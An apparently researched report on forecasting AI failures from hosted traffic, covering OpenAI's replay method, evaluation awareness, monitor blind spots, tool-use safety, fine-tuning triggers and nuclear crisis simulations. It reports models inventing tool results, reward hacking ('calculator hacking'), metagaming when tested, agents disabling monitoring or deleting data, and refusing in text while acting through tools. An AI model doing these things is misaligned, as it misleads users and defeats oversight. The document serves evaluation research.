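A developer can check how well its records predict failures by making a forecast, releasing the model and counting the failures that occur. OpenAI researchers did this for several ChatGPT models with a method called *deployment simulation*, which replays real past conversations with a new model. Williams and colleagues used one set of ChatGPT conversations to forecast failures in a later set. Their results compare forecasts with real use and show whether failure rates carry over from one version of a product to the next, but they are less direct evidence about closed networks.

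### Replaying old conversations

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave in ChatGPT before it replaces GPT-5.2. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
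3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind already on the list, a grader model (GPT-5 Thinking) labels the new replies according to fixed instructions. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader works through real GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven covered content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished work. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

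For the earlier models, the researchers worked out the forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the replay environment and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

They compared the replay method with two simpler ones. *Challenging prompts*, a test OpenAI already used in its safety reports, consists of past conversations chosen because a model had misbehaved in them. The other method uses the old model's rate of misbehavior as the forecast for the new one.

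### How the forecasts compared with what happened

Challenging prompts exist for only nine of the 20 content categories. Over three launches, there were 13 cases in those nine categories where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for challenging prompts. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

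The 92% is easy to misread. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gave the figure right after mentioning the 20 categories, which could suggest that it covers all of them. In a forum version of the work, Williams and colleagues attribute it to "our GPT-5.4 study", but GPT-5.4 supplied only four of the 13 cases, and replay got all four right.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5×, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

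| Kind of misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

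Replay did best in the first row, where the rate tripled between the two models and it forecast the new rate almost exactly. In the last row, the rate also tripled, but replay forecast a steep fall, and its forecast rate was 21 times too low.

Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome (20 categories at three launches), the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every one of these models, and any method that gets this broad pattern right will score well. Calculated from the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues list, the correlation is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

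The researchers' main registered hypothesis was that replay would beat the old rates. They scored a forecast rate *p* against the K flagged replies they later found among N:

> score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If neither method were better, the difference in each category could as easily have had the opposite sign, so the researchers calculated the average difference for every possible combination of signs. Of these combinations, 66% were at least as favorable to replay as the real one (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the hypothesis.

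This score gives common misbehavior the most weight, and a few categories decided the result. Replay's loss on presenting known falsehoods almost exactly canceled its gain on invented tool results, and most of its remaining deficit came from the disguised calculations. Replay did better where rates had changed more. Its forecast was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the nine that changed less.

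Replay beat challenging prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers say the result should not be treated as confirmatory because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. One error was a typo that gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 74 for presenting known falsehoods instead of the true 268. The typo had made their method look better, and they published the results from before and after the corrections.

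### Errors from the replay and errors from the conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the replay environment differs from the real ChatGPT, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Since the conversations are the same in both, any difference between the replayed and real rates must come from the environment. Comparing that replay with GPT-5.4's replay on GPT-5.2's conversations isolates the effect of the different conversations.

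The two errors can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 real replies. Replaying it on its own conversations gives 10, because the replay environment halves the rate. Replaying it on the old model's conversations gives 20, because those conversations provoke the misbehavior twice as often. The forecast then matches the real rate, even though each error is a factor of two.

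In the GPT-5.4 study, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the 21× one. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they sampled replies through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

OpenAI sees this as good news because it expects the environment to be easier to improve than the match between old and new conversations. That is reasonable for ChatGPT, but both errors are likely to be larger for a network that the developer can't enter. The 2.5× figure reflects how conversations changed between one ChatGPT model and its successor a few months later. Conversations at an intelligence agency surely differ from ChatGPT's by more than that. The developer would also have to imitate databases and tools it has never seen.

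The researchers tracked failure rates week by week. In the typical category, rates varied more while one model was in use than they changed from that model to the next, though the largest swings came with new models. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so the researchers can't say how much of the variation came from users. A move to a closed network may change both the instructions and the users.

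### Calculator hacking and other unlisted failures

OpenAI calls the misbehavior in the last row of the table *calculator hacking*. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had looked something up. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the whole period.

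They report that their automated audit would have caught the problem before GPT-5.1's release. They ran this check after they knew about the problem, and they describe the result as limited evidence from a single, fairly common behavior. Still, none of the replayed replies came from a user's complaint or a test written with calculators in mind, so the method can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to test for.

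For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of failure, in line with the registered hypothesis that none would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The calculation of that threshold is more demanding than the rule of three. The researchers assumed that the audit would certainly notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000. A kind with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average and would have about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, which raises the total chance of missing one to 5%.

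This works only if the audit detects a new kind of failure once it has ten examples. OpenAI tested something similar on its coding agents and reported the result in the system card (the safety report it publishes with a model) for GPT-5.5. Its monitor grades each agent's misbehavior from 0 to 4, and staff mainly review cases graded 3 or 4. The researchers removed one known category at a time from the monitor's instructions to see how it would grade misbehavior they didn't cover. Of the cases that had been graded 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half still got a 3. So the monitor detected most of the unfamiliar misbehavior but graded more than half of these cases below the level that staff mainly review. OpenAI said it was building a further stage to pick out unusual cases with lower grades.

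This matters when using hosted traffic to predict failures in closed networks, because the developer's graders would also be unfamiliar with a failure that arises only there. Even if a customer ran the developer's monitor on its own logs, the monitor might label the worst new problems as minor.

### Forecasts from old public chats

The researchers also tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that Potts and Sudhof had searched for unnoticed failures. If failure rates depended heavily on who was asking and when, these older chats should predict ChatGPT's failure rates in 2026 poorly.

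The tests forecast failures fairly well. Two accounts of this work report different figures because they cover different models, so the table lists them separately.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Typical error of WildChat forecasts | 2.44× on average, against 1.75× with recent ChatGPT conversations | 95% of forecasts within about 11× |
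| Average error for dishonest behavior | 2.5× if the grader could read the model's reasoning, 3.1× if not | 3.6× if it could, 4.0× if not |
| Comparing models | Picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 with real use, category by category |

The error of about 3× reported in both accounts is an average over the three models covered in both. Both also report that recent conversations gave better forecasts than old ones.

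In the most striking result, Sheahan and Carroll found that the old chats, from well over a year before GPT-5.1 existed, triggered calculator hacking in that model at about the same rate as in real use. This is good evidence that some defects come from training and will appear for almost any group of users who ask roughly ordinary questions.

Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most connected to agents as in the other categories. The six are calculator hacking, lying about tools, promising background work, misrepresenting finished work, fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty.

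The 37× figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post. The six make up most of the eight dishonesty categories, whose average error was only 3.6×. An error factor can't be less than 1, so with that average, six of the eight can't have had errors 37 times as large as the others. Sheahan and Carroll call the 37× figure "raw", so they may have used a different kind of average, one that a few very large misses can dominate. It is safer to conclude that these six were clearly worse, which a second statistical measure also found, than to rely on the size of the gap.

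The six failures for which the old chats were least reliable include fabricating facts and concealing uncertainty. These are among the failures that would matter most in careful document work, because they can ruin an intelligence summary or a patient's record even when no agent is involved. The real rates that Sheahan and Carroll used came from ChatGPT, where long-running agents are rare, and neither account tests the old chats against deployments where agents do most of the work.

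WildChat is also more similar to ChatGPT than its age suggests, because both are general chat services used by the public. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

### The match with audits of high-stakes behavior

Sheahan and Carroll's comparison with Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, also started from WildChat. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without listing what to look for. Eleven of the models also appeared in a chart of Petri scores that Leike had published. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.97 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

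Sheahan and Carroll thought the match between the two rankings might reflect a general safety quality, or just ordinary faults that also drive Petri's scores. Both rankings may also partly reflect when the models were released, since models had improved over time on the WildChat measure much as they had on Petri's. If newer models are better at nearly everything, any two measures of quality will rank models from different years in a similar order. A fairer test would compare models released within a few months of each other.

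The WildChat method that matched Petri at 0.97 matched real ChatGPT rates at only 0.57 when it ranked OpenAI's own models within single categories. The two numbers measure different things, and ranking five related models on one rare fault is much harder than ranking 11 models from competing companies on overall quality. But a customer deciding whether to replace one model with its successor faces the harder problem.

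The judge could also have favored models like itself, since OpenAI's models share policies and training. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order of the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Sheahan and Carroll inferred some of the model names in Leike's chart from release dates.

### Whether models recognize a replay as a test

A model may behave better when it recognizes that someone is testing it, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed full transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test and for *metagaming*, or any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

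| Measure | Real ChatGPT use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6× of real use | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | Within 2.6× of real use | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests included well-known sets of programming and math problems, as well as scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. The separate copy seems to have recognized them mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

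This advantage of replay also held for a later model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed more than GPT-5.5 on a set of test tasks, but hardly at all in replayed conversations. Forecasts from replay are therefore less likely than ordinary test scores to reflect good behavior that a model shows only because it thinks it is being tested.

Replaying ChatGPT conversations doesn't address the worry that a model might recognize high stakes and behave differently. A model that behaved well in those conversations but badly on a military network would pass the test.

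A commenter on the forum version of the study reported seeing models remark that they were in a test when tools returned errors or when a file had changed since the model last read it, in real use as well as in replays. If that is right, a model on an air-gapped network, where web searches fail and old software misbehaves, might treat real work as a test more often than it does in ChatGPT. This is a guess, but an operator that can read the model's reasoning could check it by searching it for such remarks.

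The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has worked on the same problem using invented settings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an addition to Petri that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company. This approach needs no private logs, so outsiders can use it. However, it can't forecast how often a failure will occur, because nobody knows how often the invented situations arise in real work.

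### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying a chat mostly requires its text. But an agent's next step may depend on files, databases and websites, and the researchers can't give an unreleased model access to the real ones, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools by generating what each would have returned.

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. The imitation was poor until they gave the imitating model the record of what had happened in the original task, a copy of the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. To test the imitation, they showed a judge model the real ending of a task beside a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time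 without these aids and 49.5% with all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

The replaying model was GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card for that model gives a similar figure of 47.5%. In the later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulated ending won 42% of the time. That test also used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead of GPT-5.4, so some of the drop may be due to a better judge.

The method did pass one check on agents. Replaying staff tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions OpenAI considers seriously objectionable, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. When staff used the new model, OpenAI's monitoring found increases of a similar size, although these actions remained rare.

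OpenAI had both the forecast and the outcome here because both concerned its own employees. In the system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, it warns that such results are more useful as a signal about its internal use than as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, because the two groups use the models differently. OpenAI knows far more about how outside customers use its models than it could know about use on a classified network, yet it still won't treat results from its employees as a measure of safety for those customers. This is a judgment, not a measurement, but it comes from the people with the best data.

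OpenAI changed its replay software so much after GPT-5.5 that it couldn't fairly compare its forecasts for that model with the outcomes. It did replay GPT-5.5 on the model's own conversations to measure the error from the environment alone, and the median error was 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for misaligned behavior. To limit the effect of such errors, it now replays both the old and the new model on the same conversations and reports the change, so that a fault in the environment affects both.

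### From ChatGPT to a closed network

Besides the business, API, coding-agent and attachment traffic mentioned earlier, the main study excluded Temporary Chats, use by OpenAI's staff, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with confidential work are probably more likely than others to withhold that permission. Analysts' and lawyers' work also tends to arrive as files, so the sample has the least coverage of the conversations that most resemble the uses developers can't see.

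Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that forecasts would hold after a step change in what a model can do. A model that drafts chat replies and then gains permission to approve payments has undergone such a change, even if its parameters are the same. The lowest failure rate their method can detect is about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. A catastrophic failure that occurred once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

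The 20 categories fit high-stakes work less well than their names suggest. "Fabricated facts" counts a reply only if the model's own reasoning indicates that the information isn't true. The category leaves out a date that the model sincerely misreads, or a claim that it adds to a summary without any sign of doubt. These are the errors that Khlaaf and others worry about in intelligence work. The accuracy of replay forecasts for them is therefore unknown, although OpenAI says the method could forecast any measurable property of a model's behavior.

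The graders rely on models' written reasoning, which may also become a weakness. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model's reasoning reveals less about what it is doing, graders will find fewer cases of deliberate deception, so the measured rate could fall even if the model's behavior hasn't improved.

OpenAI could run a much closer test with data it already has. It could use consumer conversations to forecast failure rates among its business customers, then check the forecasts against the traffic its contracts allow it to examine. In the published agent work, the researchers forecast staff coding tasks from other staff coding tasks, so they did not test forecasts from one setting to another. Williams and colleagues ask other developers to measure how well public chats predict their own models' behavior. WildChat, which consists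 of old conversations with OpenAI's models, may suit those models better than others.

A customer could also use the method itself, because it has the past requests that the developer lacks. An agency about to replace its model could replay its past requests with the new one, inside its own network, and have a grader model and a few cleared staff label the results. If the new model misbehaved as often as GPT-5.4 did in ChatGPT, the agency could expect to find about ten invented tool results and two cases of calculator hacking in 5,000 requests. It would probably find no extremist content, which ChatGPT produced about five times in 100,000 replies.

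## Experiments that change the model, its setup or the task

A replay tries to change only the model. Other experiments change something else, such as the documents a model receives, the tools it can use, its training or the task. Self-hosted uses often differ from hosted ones in these ways. If a failure persists when researchers change one of them, a developer that finds the failure in hosted traffic has reason to expect it in self-hosted deployments it can't see. If the failure appears or disappears with the change, hosted traffic may mislead the developer. All the experiments below took place in laboratories, and only some include a condition that resembles ordinary chat.

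### Radiology questions with and without evidence

A hospital that hosts a model can connect it to reference material, which supplies relevant passages when the model answers. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects errors. They tested 34 publicly released models, with between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters, on 200 written radiology questions, each with four or five possible answers. A radiologist had already marked the wrong answers that could lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them. The researchers counted choosing one of these as a *high-risk error*, and also as *dangerous overconfidence* if the model gave much the same answer each time they repeated the question.

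Every model answered every question in six conditions, which produced 40,800 answers. The closed-book condition is the closest to ordinary chat.

| Condition | What the model received besides the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | A radiologist's short explanation of the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
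| Conflicting evidence | The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | Passages from one search of Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | A report compiled from several rounds of searching and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | As many retrieved passages as the model could take in | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

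Clean evidence cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, mainly because it nearly gave away the answer. The radiologist knew the correct option when writing each explanation, typically about 32 words long, and the model only had to match the explanation to an option. Wind and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how much good evidence can help. A hospital could not supply such evidence for a new patient without already knowing the diagnosis.

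The models were wrong less often with clean evidence, but the share of their wrong answers that were high-risk barely changed, from 45% in the closed-book condition to 44%.

Safety and accuracy diverged mostly between the two kinds of retrieval. Agentic retrieval was more accurate than standard retrieval, but it produced slightly more high-risk errors and more dangerous overconfidence. Accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, so it can rise when a system corrects several harmless mistakes but adds a few dangerous ones. Models also repeated their high-risk errors more consistently with the agentic report than with no retrieved material. This is plausibly because a coherent report built on the wrong passage steers the model to the same mistake every time.

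This divergence is smaller than the paper's title suggests. High-risk errors rose by 0.7 percentage points from standard to agentic retrieval, or between one and two questions out of 200 for the average model. Compared with closed-book answering, agentic retrieval increased dangerous overconfidence in 18 models and reduced it in 14.

Wind and colleagues also calculated that the condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family explained 8%. They conclude that clinical safety depends more on the deployment than on the model. But that result depends heavily on which conditions they included. More than 95% of the variation between the six average error rates comes from the gap between the two conditions with the radiologist's explanation and the four without it. A hospital that adds ordinary retrieval should expect roughly the drop from 12.0% to about 10%.

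High-risk errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error in the closed-book condition. The published counts imply that these 15 questions produced about 46% of all high-risk errors, and that about 73% of the answers to them were high-risk errors, compared with 7% for the other 185 questions. All 34 models got the worst question wrong, and 33 chose a high-risk answer.

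The study was not designed to explain this clustering. On many of the worst questions, models tended to choose the same wrong option, which suggests that they share gaps in what they learned or that the cases closely resemble a different diagnosis. A question that every model fails may also be ambiguous or have a wrong official answer. Changing the setup did not remove the problem, and several questions still had high-risk error rates above 60% averaged over all six conditions.

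Clustering also weakens the safeguard of having a person check only cases where different vendors' models disagree. Wind and colleagues had groups of three models vote on each answer. In the closed-book condition, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions, so there was no disagreement to alert a reviewer.

If a case that nearly every model gets wrong in any setup occurs in hosted traffic, the hosted model would probably get it wrong too. The developer could then learn of the failure if somebody recognizes the error. But because failures cluster in such cases, the average failure rate in hosted traffic could badly understate the rate at a specialist hospital that sees them every week.

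The absolute error rates are uncertain. A second radiologist independently labelled the same options and agreed with the first on whether an option was high-risk only 59.8% of the time. The second radiologist tended to call more options high-risk, so using those labels would probably have given higher error rates. The questions also had no images, and the models did not have to write a report.

### From refusing in words to acting with tools

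In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses when it has tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and legal work. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, with tools, and with tools and added pressure. The tools let the model, for example, retrieve a patient's record or file a regulatory submission. Fixed rules flagged forbidden actions, such as a tool call that lacked the required authorization.

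The five open-weight models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests in plain chat. When the researchers gave the models tools, without added pressure, 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused led to an unsafe tool call.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, share that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
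| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R's low rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal, 8%, is less reassuring than it looks, because the model used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised the rate to 18%. Instructions that stressed safety cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. A developer that can't see a customer's instructions can't know which of these rates applies.

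The researchers also measured a signal inside the models that is associated with refusal. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. The weaker signal explains only part of the gap, because restoring it to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all.

A model's words and actions can conflict within a single reply. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found cases in all six models they tested where the text refused a request while the tool call carried it out. There were 219 such cases even when the instructions stressed safety. A reviewer who read only the text would record each one as a successful refusal. The paper is unrelated to Khlaaf's report of nearly the same name.

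These results are a strong reason not to judge agents by consumer chats. They are a weaker objection to using hosted traffic in general, because developers' APIs already carry many tool calls, which developers can inspect along with the text. Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts also named specific tools, so some of the effect may come from the wording. A self-hosted model without tools, such as Claude in Maven by Kahn's account, makes no tool calls and so cannot fail through them.

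### Training a model on narrow data

Customers can also fine-tune a model on examples from their own field. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, but its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that tested only medical knowledge would have noticed little change. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites earlier work in which training on harmless data, grade-school math problems, also weakened a model's safety behavior.

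Doctors are unlikely to ask their hospital's model how to make illegal drugs, so the lost refusals may matter less there than mistakes about patients. There is less evidence about those mistakes. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text. The medical version did worse on every safety measure. In 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographics, it made biased judgments in 13 and the original did so in 6. With so few pairs, two equally biased models would differ by at least that much about 11% of the time.

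Medical training can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models as controllers for a robot that attends to patients. One family of medical models was consistently safer than its general counterparts, three were less safe, and for a fifth family the effect depended on the model's size. A developer that knows only that a hospital fine-tuned its model therefore can't tell whether the model became safer or less safe. The same uncertainty applies to Claude Gov's reduced refusals.

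Narrow training can also change a model's behavior outside the task it was trained on. In earlier experiments, a model trained to write insecure code without warning anyone praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that ordinary questions may fail to reveal it.

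Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and its score on a test of truthfulness did not drop. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

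In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. They then told the models to format their answers as Python code, which made the prompts resemble the training data. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Training a model on up to 10,000 examples of good behavior after the insecure code did not remove the problem either.

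This experiment supports the critics most, because the model showed no apparent bad behavior on a baseline of ordinary questions. A customer that fine-tunes a model then uses it on work that resembles the training data, so the cue that triggers the bad behavior would always be present. The developer would see nothing unusual if it tested the customer's version on ordinary chats. However, the researchers chose harmful examples deliberately, and no hospital would train a model on poisonous recipes. But an agency that trained a model on its own old software might include security flaws by accident.

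An unaltered model could have hidden triggers too. Developers sometimes tell a model in its training examples that a bad behavior is allowed in that setting, so that the behavior doesn't spread to other settings. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used this method, called *inoculation prompting*, on its models. In their experiments, it prevented misbehavior on ordinary questions, but instructions similar to those in the training examples could bring the misbehavior back. This triggering effect was weaker but still present in the tests that most resembled Anthropic's training.

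*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) is more encouraging. Only two of the 12 open-weight models it tested consistently became misaligned after narrow training. Both were DeepSeek or Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters, so smaller models seem less prone to this. Stopping training earlier avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the improvement on the task, which is useful to a customer with the staff to monitor training. But Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest the customer should also test the finished model with prompts that resemble its training data.

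### Compression and serving software

Large models need expensive hardware, so institutions that host their own often compress them. *Quantization* compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model approximates the one the developer trained and tested.

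*Silent Alarm* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that quantization usually makes a model somewhat less safe and worse at following instructions, but can also strengthen refusals. In some of that research, moderate 4-bit quantization preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) argues that good answers from a quantized model are not evidence that it is still safe.

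The software that runs a model can affect its behavior even when the parameters are identical. OpenAI's researchers suspected that a software mismatch caused the worst errors in their replay forecasts. An institution running a model on its own servers may well use different software from the developer's.

Compression and serving software should be easier for a developer to study than most other differences between hosted and self-hosted use, because neither involves secret data. If a customer says which compression and software it uses, the developer can replay hosted conversations through the same setup and compare the failure rates.

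### Advice in a nuclear crisis

Few people ask a consumer chatbot to advise a government in a nuclear crisis, so researchers have to simulate one. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study in which five models played countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, and all of them were prone to sudden escalation. Later simulations use newer models and vary the circumstances more systematically.

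*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 151 invented scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model advised, and ran each prompt five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In half of the scenarios, the model chose how far a nuclear-armed country should escalate, from not at all to using nuclear weapons.

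Models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of those answers, but they recommended a nuclear threat much more often. The combined rate of the two ranged from 8% for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM-4.7. Averaged over the models, it was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. Sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models.

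When an escalation prompt was run five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Hosted traffic would rarely expose this inconsistency, because a user normally asks once and sees one answer. A developer could find it by running the same prompt many times, but would first have to think of the prompt.

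In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play against each other as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose its real action, which could be different. The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate accidents.

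At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in games with one, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. These samples are small, and the deadlines were part of different stories, so other details may have contributed.

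GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It almost never recommended using nuclear weapons as an adviser answering a single question, but it always used them as a leader trying to win a long game with a deadline. The rates aren't directly comparable, since a game gives a model many chances to escalate, but the same model behaved very differently in the two tasks.

Neither study includes ordinary chat or a human group for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether models escalate more in a crisis than their hosted behavior would suggest, or more than people would. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

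The simulations also leave out much of how governments make decisions. A real adviser can ask for more information, consult allies or propose a conditional offer. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of other answers. In arms control, every model that rejected the listed options proposed conditional cooperation. So the fixed list of options explains some of the apparent refusal to cooperate. Payne's games used invented countries and fixed victory conditions, and rewarded winning, which may have made bluffing and escalation look like good play.

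Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The simulations are most relevant to cases where a model's summary or list of options shapes what a commander considers, but neither simulation tested that directly.

### Which failures persisted

The table sorts the results by whether behavior stayed the same when the researchers changed something.

| What the researchers changed | Baseline resembling chat | What persisted | What changed |
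|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in radiology questions (Wind and colleagues) | Roughly: the question alone, but multiple-choice | Some questions defeated most models in every setup; wrong answers stayed confident | High-risk errors, from 12.0% down to 2.6% |
| Access to tools (Gupta and colleagues) | Yes, the same requests in chat | Every model made some unsafe calls | Many chat refusals did not carry over to tool calls |
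| Training on consultations (*SafeTune*) | The same model before training | Medical accuracy | Refusals of harmful requests |
| Training on partly harmful data (Dubiński and colleagues) | Yes, ordinary questions | Good behavior on ordinary questions | Misaligned answers appeared when prompts resembled the training data |
| Country, wording and repeated runs (Jensen and colleagues) | No | Nuclear use stayed rare | Nuclear threats varied with all three |
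| Deadlines in a nuclear game (Payne) | No | No model made a concession | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |

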